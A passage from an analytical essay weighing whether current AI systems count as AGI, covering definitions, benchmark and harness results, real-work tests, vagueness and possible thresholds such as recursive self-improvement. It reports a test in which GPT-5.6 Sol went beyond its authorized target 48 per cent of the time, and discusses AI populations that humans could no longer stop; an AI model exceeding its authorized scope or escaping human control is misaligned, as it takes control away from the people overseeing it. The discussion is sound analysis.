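Chen and colleagues judged that leading language models had reached the first two tiers. They don't require machines to reach the third, because few humans do. For the first tier, Johnson mentions a Turing test from March 2025 in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human.

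The tiers are less informative about machines than about people. Someone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can certainly count the chairs in a room, but a system with a jagged profile may succeed at something hard and still fail at something easy. In a discussion of the article, Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a commenter described asking models for a picture of a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but attached the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. Someone had to try this easy task to discover the failure, which another commenter expected engineers to fix within one to three years.

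A third commenter thought the comparison was too generous to machines, which have far more data, memory and energy than any human. The commenter likened it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. But an aeroplane flies even though it also burns far more energy than a bird. The cannonball doesn't count as flying because it can't steer, so the useful question is how well AI systems perform when conditions change.

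### The look-up table

In a comment on Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin says he thinks the argument fails at its first step. He points out that a large enough look-up table could perform any task that people set and answer by keyboard. The table would list a suitable reply to every possible input, and the machine would only have to print the matching one. Nobody would call this machine intelligent, though the people who wrote the table would have to be. Intelligence therefore can't consist of the ability to do the tasks.

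No one could build such a table. With 30 characters on the keyboard, there are 30¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁸, possible messages of 100 characters, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin answers that size doesn't matter, because the table shows that an unintelligent system could in principle give good answers. He thinks language models show that such a system doesn't have to be bigger than the universe.

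This last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about. The size of the table also matters more than Maudlin allows. Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and evidence can be good without being a guarantee. A program that fits in a data centre and answers a huge variety of new questions can't have stored all the answers, so it must work them out by some more compact method. This rules out the look-up table as an explanation, though whether the method counts as intelligence is still open.

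Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any level of performance could persuade him. "No, of course not," he replied. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject such criticisms. They call them prescriptive because the critics require a system to be built in a certain way as well as to pass the tests. If an unintelligent system passes a test, they say, people should improve the test.

Maudlin could still accept evidence about how a model works. A commenter on Leiter Reports points to research on "induction heads", small mechanisms inside language models that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. This works even with made-up words, so it is a procedure rather than a list of stored answers. But it is very simple, and researchers would need a great many such findings before anyone could say that a model reasons in a way suitably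 similar to ours.

### Performance and competence

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on tests do not amount to general competence. For example, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from those without, and the birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. This does not show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

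The most telling evidence they cite is an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The people and the models often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently became less confident or withheld judgement, whereas the models tended to answer confidently even when the uncertainty was stated in the input. A test that scored only the verdicts would not have shown this difference.

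Chen and colleagues reply to the related complaint that models "hallucinate", or make things up, by saying that people also have false memories and biases, and often state them with confidence. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that AI can make completely different mistakes from ours, and another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually say where their knowledge ends. The critics seem to be right that knowing one's limits is part of competence. Models have improved at this but are still not good at it. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed at 51 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, down from 92 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

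Quattrociocchi and colleagues also complain that developers train models on benchmark questions or very similar ones. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept this. They say a person who passes a law exam probably knows a lot of law that wasn't on it, but a model that passes may have practised on exactly that type of question. Both sides therefore want tests with unfamiliar problems.

The economic evidence in *Rumors* is weaker. One of its sources estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The economic studies it cites date from 2023 to 2025, and companies can be slow to adopt even very capable systems. Chen and colleagues add that profitability may result from intelligence but is not part of it.

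Newer results have made some of the other objections out of date. *Rumors* describes AI's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as mostly a rapid search through existing techniques, and notes that some of these problems had remained open because they were obscure. Since then, GPT-5.6 Sol has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. The conjecture says that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, one can choose a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Graph theorists had worked on it for decades, so obscurity doesn't explain why it stayed open. In September, as the AGI Society notes, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations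 of fluid flow. A stronger internal model generated the proof, and OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and verify it. AI has arguably reached the third tier, at least in mathematics.

*Rumors* also says that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, but this is less true than it was. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty in six months. However, a game has fixed rules and a clear result, which much human work lacks.

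### Autonomy and memory

The next objection is that language models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues agree that the models don't start anything unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to give them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require initiative, because an oracle that gave accurate answers only when consulted would still be intelligent.

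Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, was shocked by how short this reply was. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge from one area to another, form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. If so, the oracle might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. He also suggests that on this view language models couldn't qualify even in principle.

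That last suggestion now looks too strong. In ARC-AGI-3, the set of small video games described earlier, nobody tells the player the goal. GPT-6 Astra had to infer it from what happened on the screen, plan how to reach it and correct its plans, and it did so extremely well. It didn't decide to play the games, but most jobs demand more autonomy in working out goals within a task than in choosing the task. An accountant whose manager says "sort out these accounts" has to work out many smaller goals, but doesn't need to have thought of the assignment.

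AI systems working on tasks that people give them can still exceed the intended scope. OpenAI tested whether its models would do this when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the company's usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, so the test doesn't show independent goals, but it would be inaccurate to say that GPT-5.6 Sol only does what people ask.

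One objection to calling current systems human-level is that a child learns a language from far fewer examples than a model needs. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. Freschi argues that the gap is so large that it suggests a different process, with the child recognizing patterns and the model relying on the quantity of examples. Since then, Astra has learned unfamiliar games with less experience than people needed. ARC Prize found that in one set-up it used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline. The foundation had expected such efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI. The objection still applies to the vast amount of data used to train the model before it saw any of the games.

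The other problem is retaining what one has learned. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, and success within a single game doesn't show that a model will remember anything about it next week. David Duffy, also on Daily Nous, compares the models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory. He doesn't think such a deficit means that someone isn't generally intelligent. This is a good answer if the question is whether a model has general intelligence, but a much worse one if AGI means the ability to do most jobs, because few employers could keep someone who had to relearn the job every day.

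### Many abilities under one name

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to the question itself. He calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and thinks the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. He also notes that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that people often use for superintelligence and associate with science-fiction robots. The term could therefore mislead even a reader who accepts everything they say about general intelligence.

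On Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out a similar shift in the Nature article, which defines AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do but then rejects the idea that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, calling it human-centred bias. Chen and colleagues could openly exclude physical tasks, as most definitions do, but they would then be choosing a list of tasks instead of discovering what intelligence is.

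They could reply to Magnus that people's abilities are also a mixed collection, and that we call people intelligent without listing every ability. That works when the abilities usually occur together, as they do in people. When they don't, a single word hides the differences that matter. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already said that general intelligence needs a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a yes or no, although the title of their essay amounts to a yes.

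### The claims for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he would leave readers to decide whether the model was AGI, but added, "I think we're there." The company defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot (2026) pointed out that Huang had said so before, and said he sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips.

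*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI very poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. In the article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks which humans "generally smarter than humans" refers to, at which tasks, and with what tools. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

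Gary Marcus, one of the three critics who wrote *Rumors*, was delighted that GPT-6 Astra built explicit symbolic descriptions of the games it played, an approach he had championed for nearly a decade (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). For him, the key question was whether it would do so reliably elsewhere. He responded to Huang's announcement by saying it came with "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

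The AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. These include Turing's game, the coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the employment test, which requires it to do ordinary human jobs. The evidence for Turing's game, and for a test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, came from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some other proposed aspects of intelligence. The society also included ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on, with success at eight counting as strong evidence of generality. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

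The society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. A different model generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof is evidence about OpenAI's progress but much weaker evidence about whether Astra is AGI. The warning also applies to the Nature article's claims about "current LLMs" in general. If one model wins the olympiad medal and another holds the best conversations, neither has been shown to be as versatile as the two together.

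Astra's test results were mixed. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam. On an Artificial Analysis index that combines several tests, it scored 61, the same as the model it replaced and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web. This independent average therefore gave no sign that Astra had become the first AGI. OpenAI also changed five of the figures in its announcement after publishing it, and not all of the changes favoured Astra.

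### One model, two scores

Much of the excitement came from OpenAI's reported score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize published both that score and a score of 62.7 per cent for the same model on the same games. The difference came from the harness, the software around the model.

A language model doesn't retain its reasoning from one request to the next unless the software sends it back. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could write notes and choose which to keep. In the other set-up, the Provider Adapter, it could also reuse its earlier reasoning, which OpenAI's system preserved in a form that outsiders can't read. The system also condensed long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores, in per cent, at each setting for how much it reasons before it acts.

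| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra scored 34 points higher at the lowest reasoning setting with memory of its earlier work than at the highest setting without it. More reasoning improved its score considerably in the standard harness, apart from an odd result at "low", but made little difference in the harness with memory.

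It isn't obvious which of Astra's scores to compare with people's, but the one from the Provider Adapter seems fairer. The human players had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. In the standard harness, Astra had only its notes. Nothing in the Provider Adapter was specific to the games, and The Next Web notes that any developer can use the same features. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

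In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent, a very large improvement. Many news stories unfairly compared Sol's score with the 99.9 per cent Astra got in a different harness. OpenAI had reported in July that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations roughly tripled Sol's scores. With these two settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. With Nvidia's own harness, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level.

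A claim about human-level AI can be about a model or a whole system, and the answer may differ between them. ARC Prize now reports scores for both because it considers them separate questions. A commenter on Leiter Reports sees a deeper difficulty in asking whether "it" is intelligent. The commenter argues that no natural fact determines whether "it" is GPT-5, one conversation with GPT-5 or all the electrical activity in the data centre, whereas we can easily tell Kant from Marx. Someone replied, correctly, that language models exist now and did not in 1926, but that doesn't establish where one model ends and another begins.

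For most purposes, Burnell and colleagues seem right to rate the whole system, as long as anyone making a claim about it says what it contains. Memory that works for any task is part of the system's ability, unlike software that outsiders write for a particular test. Test-specific software that the system writes itself falls in between. ARC Prize also gave Astra a place to run its own code, and Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. The human players had no such tools, but Astra wrote its own, so it should get most of the credit for them.

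Rating the system also means counting its cost. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or at least $171 per game, since ARC-AGI-3 has at most 110 non-public games. ARC Prize paid human participants about $13 per attempt, plus $5 if they finished. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent by December, again with the Provider Adapter.

### A test on real work

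Quattrociocchi and colleagues raised the question of how well the systems do outside tests, which games with fixed rules don't settle. To investigate, in October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. It judged the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average.

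Newer models came out within weeks, and Epoch tested again. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This is good evidence of a gap between benchmarks and work, because an employer relying on the index would have thought the two models interchangeable.

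In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which makes it harder for them to improve by checking themselves. These were not the silly mistakes that language models used to be known for. In one partial success, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

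Epoch is a single small employer, its staff were judging possible replacements for themselves, and most adults would also fail to meet its standard. The result therefore doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, who require only the general competence of an individual person. It does count against any claim that current systems match skilled professionals across their work. It also shows how much the combining rule matters, because if a report meets 82 per cent of the criteria but lacks the main finding, someone still has to do the research.

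### Verdicts by definition

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, is unusual in stating a definition before giving a verdict. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, and answers "almost". He says the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors, but they still leave AI well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

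The table applies the evidence to his definition and the others. Where the second column has no name, the verdict is an inference from the results above. Current systems meet the definitions that mainly require breadth or that compare a system with one person at a time. They fail those that require professional quality across nearly all work, some of which also require low cost.

| Definition | Do current systems meet it? | Main reason |
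|---|---|---|
| Can attempt almost any task a user describes | Yes, since 2023 (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Models do tasks for which nobody trained them |
| As broadly competent as an individual person | Yes (Chen and colleagues) | Good conversation and expert-level problem solving |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | Yes, according to Brockman | The wording doesn't say which humans or at what |
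| As good as most experts at most computer-based intellectual tasks | Almost (Mollick) | Well behind people in parts of many tasks |
| Levels of AGI ("Competent") | Possibly | Too few tasks have a sound baseline of skilled adults |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not shown | It requires months of searching without finding a weakness |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not shown (ARC Prize) | Success so far is on one kind of game |
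| Well-educated adult | No, for GPT-5 | It scored 57 per cent, with zero for memory storage |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | Weak results on real work, and limited autonomy |
| TED-AI | No | No model met Hong's employee standard on any task |
| HLMI (recent surveys) | No | Machines would have to do every task better and more cheaply |

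## Is there a threshold, or only gradual change?

Current AI systems meet some definitions of AGI and fail others, so there is no agreed date for AGI's arrival. Many people still expect a threshold, by which they may mean that the word "AGI" has a sharp boundary, that a machine's abilities will jump at some point, or that the consequences will. None of these implies the others. A pupil whose exam mark rises from 49 to 50 has learned hardly anything more, but may now get into university. A child who learns to ride a bicycle in an afternoon gains an ability suddenly, but little else changes.

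### The heap

An ancient paradox about heaps of sand shows how a word can lack a sharp boundary. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Anyone who accepts both statements must conclude, after removing 9,999 grains one at a time, that the single remaining grain is a heap. The same reasoning applies to AGI. A system that can do every mental task people can do is AGI, and losing the ability to do one task out of thousands never seems to change that. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a pocket calculator is AGI.

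Philosophers disagree about where the mistake is. Some think there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, though nobody can know it. Others think truth comes in degrees, so that "this is a heap" becomes slightly less true with each grain removed. Supervaluationists consider every reasonable way of drawing the line. A pile is definitely a heap if it counts as one on all of them, and definitely not a heap if it counts as one on none. Otherwise, the question has no settled answer.

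Supervaluationism suits AGI well because researchers have written down so many rival definitions of the term. A pocket calculator fails all of them, so it is not AGI. Today's best systems meet some and fail others, so on this view it is neither true nor false that they are AGI. Further tests would change that only by showing that the systems meet every definition or none.

Chen and colleagues are therefore right that a vague word can have clear cases without an exact threshold. But their clear cases are people and calculators, and it doesn't follow that language models are a clear case either way.

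### A dispute about the standard

Vagueness can't be the whole problem, because people who disagree about AGI often don't agree on what to count, whereas people who disagree about a heap at least agree that more grains make it more of a heap. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes this point about three well-known proposals that each measure a different quantity: Google DeepMind's levels of performance, the score based on a well-educated adult, and Chollet's efficiency at learning new skills.

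In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie called words like this, including "art" and "democracy", essentially contested concepts. Competent users keep disputing the right standard for such a word, and no evidence can end the dispute. People use the word to praise as well as describe. The thing they praise has several parts, which they weigh differently, and new cases can change how they use the word. Each side also knows that others contest its use.

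Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" has several of these features and predicts that better AI will not by itself settle what AGI means. He leaves open whether it meets another of Gallie's conditions, that people who use the word in competing ways all look back to a shared example. That condition distinguishes a contested concept from a word with several meanings. Someone who uses "bank" for a riverside isn't disagreeing with someone who uses it for a lender. The obvious shared example for AGI is the human mind, but LeCun and his co-authors deny that humans are general. Some disputes about AGI may therefore be closer to the two uses of "bank", and the two sides could end them by using different words.

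Sarma and colleagues found that people who agree on a definition of AGI often still reach very different conclusions about when it will arrive, even if they work in the same organisation and have similar training and the same data. Such people may disagree about whether abilities, or their effects, are about to change suddenly.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect no sudden effects from AGI. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2025, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was impossible to miss and it affected the war immediately. They argue that AGI would be neither obvious when it arrived nor immediate in its effects.

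Their main reason is that an invention changes an economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to design products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to write rules. This took decades for electricity, computers and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 per cent, and it was remarkable because it lasted. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises his related idea that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from the failures. That takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

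Kapoor and Narayanan also separate capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, from power, which is what its surroundings allow it to change. An AI system might know enough to do a medical researcher's job but couldn't do it unless people let it run large experiments on patients. They conclude that no level of capability by itself takes control away from humans, because people decide how much power to grant. For the same reason, nobody could tell on the day of a system's release whether it would transform the economy, so a definition based on effects can be applied only in retrospect.

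This argument is strong for hospitals, schools and most companies, but weaker where a few people can act without waiting for anyone else. Someone who uses AI to break into computers doesn't need the victims to retrain their staff. AI companies can adopt their own systems at once, which makes AI research the most likely place for a sudden change. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit, since progress also depends on computing power, real-world data, and researchers not all pursuing the same fashionable ideas. But they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems. They add that either AGI or self-improving AI could come without the other.

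### A jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch believes there is a sharp boundary in ability itself. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes cases in which a small change to a limited system suddenly gives it unlimited reach. Tally marks become impractical for large numbers, but ten digits whose values depend on their position can represent any whole number. Similarly, a machine with a few basic operations can run any program, given enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks humans made a jump of this kind when they became able to create explanations, and that we can understand anything that can be explained. On this view, a mind either is a "universal explainer" or isn't, and improving a narrower system's test scores, however much, would not make it one.

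Blaise Agüera y Arcas suggested a different threshold to Musser, the mastery of language. He described language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it can go on to all the others. This isn't true of people, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still play chess or compose music. But he says language and reasoning are not cleanly separate in language models.

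The analogy with computers is good evidence that jumps to universality can happen, but it doesn't show that such a jump separates people from machines. Nobody has a test for being a universal explainer, and a system that explained a thousand new things might fail on the next. Universality also doesn't guarantee speed. In a comment on Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran points out that a universal computer can imitate any other but usually runs much more slowly, and could be much less intelligent for that reason. Even a real jump in ability may have few immediate effects. General-purpose electronic computers have existed since the 1940s, but most offices did without them for decades.

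### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good's argument, published in 1965, gives a better reason to expect a threshold. If machines can design better machines, each improvement helps to produce the next. Suppose an improvement of one unit speeds up research enough to bring a further improvement of *r* units, which brings *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total comes to

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

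The total is 2 units when *r* is 0.5 and 10 units when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and improvement continues until something outside the model stops it. A rise in *r* from 0.9 to 1.1 might look like ordinary progress at the time, but in the model it changes a large, finite gain into one without limit.

This threshold need not coincide with human-level ability. A system that matched the median adult at every mental task would probably fall short of it, because the median adult can't do AI research. But a system might cross it by being excellent at AI research, even if it was very bad at an unrelated task such as telling jokes.

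The best public evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They compared the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using an index that combines many benchmarks.

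| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR's team is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. They guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it now, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that figure is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. But AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic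 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon might.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is also for well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant but thinks it is unclear how far it extends to more complex work.

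Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the doubling implies an even larger speedup in researchers' work (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra reasons that models improve through more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three for the total to double to four, so research on methods must go three times as fast. Cotra allows for a speedup of anywhere from two to three times.

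Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the pace of progress rises only with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the pace then takes four to nine times as much labour. Because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, Cotra puts the multiple currently needed at perhaps ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, but self-reports like these are weak evidence. If Cotra is right about diminishing returns, AI has to help more and more to keep the pace at double its old rate.

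Two critics explain the acceleration differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power for their experiments, separate from what it uses to train the final model. His formula makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress then takes about 7.4 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only three times as much if compute also triples. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. One could answer that AI still deserves some credit for the extra compute if AI is the reason the company bought it. But his point matters for Good's argument, because the speed of a loop that needs ever more chips is limited by how fast people can supply them.

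In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic is merely catching up. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants for that, since they weren't good enough. Anthropic didn't speed up in 2024 but did so by about the same factor in late 2025, and the cause may be the same. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. It fits less well with the view that AI is now the main cause, but the evidence for that view is in the redacted material.

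For the question of a threshold, the shape of the trend matters more than the exact figure. A one-off leap, after which progress returned to its old pace, would not suggest a feedback loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone allowed this reading, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. A pace that doubles and then stays constant is compatible with only a weak loop, such as *r* = 0.5 in the simple model above. Only a pace that keeps rising would suggest that *r* has reached 1, and one year of data can't show a sustained rise. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so this is a serious possibility. Cotra thinks the doubling has already crossed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

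### AI that needs no human labour

Another candidate threshold is the point at which a population of AI systems could keep itself going if every human stopped working. It would have to run power stations, mine metals, make chips and build the robots that do all this. The common definitions of AGI don't require this, because most of them leave out physical work. A system could match the best professionals at every mental task and still need human electricians to maintain its power supply.

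This threshold is precise, like the one for an epidemic. Suppose, for simplicity, that every machine wears out after a year. If the machines can build replacements for only 95 per cent of their number each year, about 8 per cent of the original stock is left after fifty years. If they can build 105 per cent, the stock grows to more than eleven times its original size. People would notice little in the year when the rate passed 100 per cent, but they could no longer stop AI simply by refusing to work for it.

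Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly reply that this is about power, not capability. A self-sufficient AI population would need to control factories and mines, and people would have many chances to refuse along the way. But they might not refuse if each step was profitable and none looked decisive.

### Is the human level special?

Any of these candidate thresholds could fall well above or below the human level. Goertzel calls that level arbitrary. Musser reports that the researchers who popularized the term AGI always expected machines to go past it, because nothing suggests that humans are the peak of intelligence. Human abilities evolved for reasons that have little to do with how hard they are to build into a machine.

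Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks enormous to us but is tiny on the scale of all possible minds. He concludes that an improving AI might spend a long time below the human range and then pass through it almost at once.

Machines have so far moved through the human range slowly at some tasks and quickly at others. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical data about AI, estimates that they took about 49 years to go from a human beginner's standard to superhuman play in chess, and more than 30 in Go. In the video game StarCraft, they took about 21 years to go from beginner to top professional. They took only about three years to go from an untrained person's standard to a trained person's at sorting photographs into categories. These estimates suggest that the human range is wide, at least in games.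 But researchers chose these tasks, and the speed of progress depends on how much money and computing power they had, which was very little for the small groups who wrote chess programs in the 1960s.

Recent progress in mathematics has been much faster. Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of research-level problems on which nearly everyone would score zero. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best AI score was already about 5 per cent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

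A system's score on a test can rise steeply even when its underlying ability improves gradually. If a problem takes a hundred steps and a system gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it will solve about 0.6 per cent of such problems, assuming that its mistakes are independent and it never corrects them. If its accuracy per step gradually rises to 99.9 per cent, it will solve about 90 per cent. The rise in the score will be steeper if the test's problems are all about equally hard. The change still matters in practice, because a mathematician can use a system that solves 90 per cent of problems but has little use for one that solves hardly any.

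The human level matters in one practical respect, because a person is usually the alternative to the machine. An employer compares an AI system with the people who could do the job, so a small improvement can be decisive if it makes the system better or cheaper than they are. But the point at which this happens differs by job and changes with wages and the price of computing.

### Many crossings

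Because AI is stronger in some abilities than others, it reaches the human level in each at a different time. These times can be far apart even when progress is steady. Suppose a system has ten abilities that start at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, where 100 is the human level, and that each improves by 5 points a year. The strongest ability reaches 100 after two years, another follows every two years, and the weakest gets there after twenty.

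The system's average reaches 100 after eleven years, and it matches people on most of its abilities after twelve. It matches them on all ten only after twenty years, when its strongest ability is at 190. Each year resembles the one before it. A forecaster who pushes the arrival of AGI back by eight years may therefore have changed only the rule for combining the scores.

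## Can AI replace human thinking, or only extend it?

As AI reaches the human level at one task after another, people can hand a task over to it or use it to do the task better themselves. Economists call the first "automation" and the second "augmentation." The difference can be slight in practice, because someone who accepts help with every step may end up contributing nothing. It is also hard to say where a person's own thinking ends and a tool's work begins, a question philosophers debated long before chatbots existed.

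### The extended mind

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that some thinking takes place outside the head. One of its examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, so players often rotate a shape just to find out whether it will fit. If a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the computer does, most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The only obvious difference between the implant and the button is that the implant is inside the skull.

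Clark and Chalmers conclude from such cases that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside the head. Philosophers call this rule the parity principle.

In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If Otto had a twin who had mistakenly written "51st Street" in his own notebook, the twin would go to 51st Street. On Clark and Chalmers's view,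 the twins would have different beliefs even if their brains were identical.

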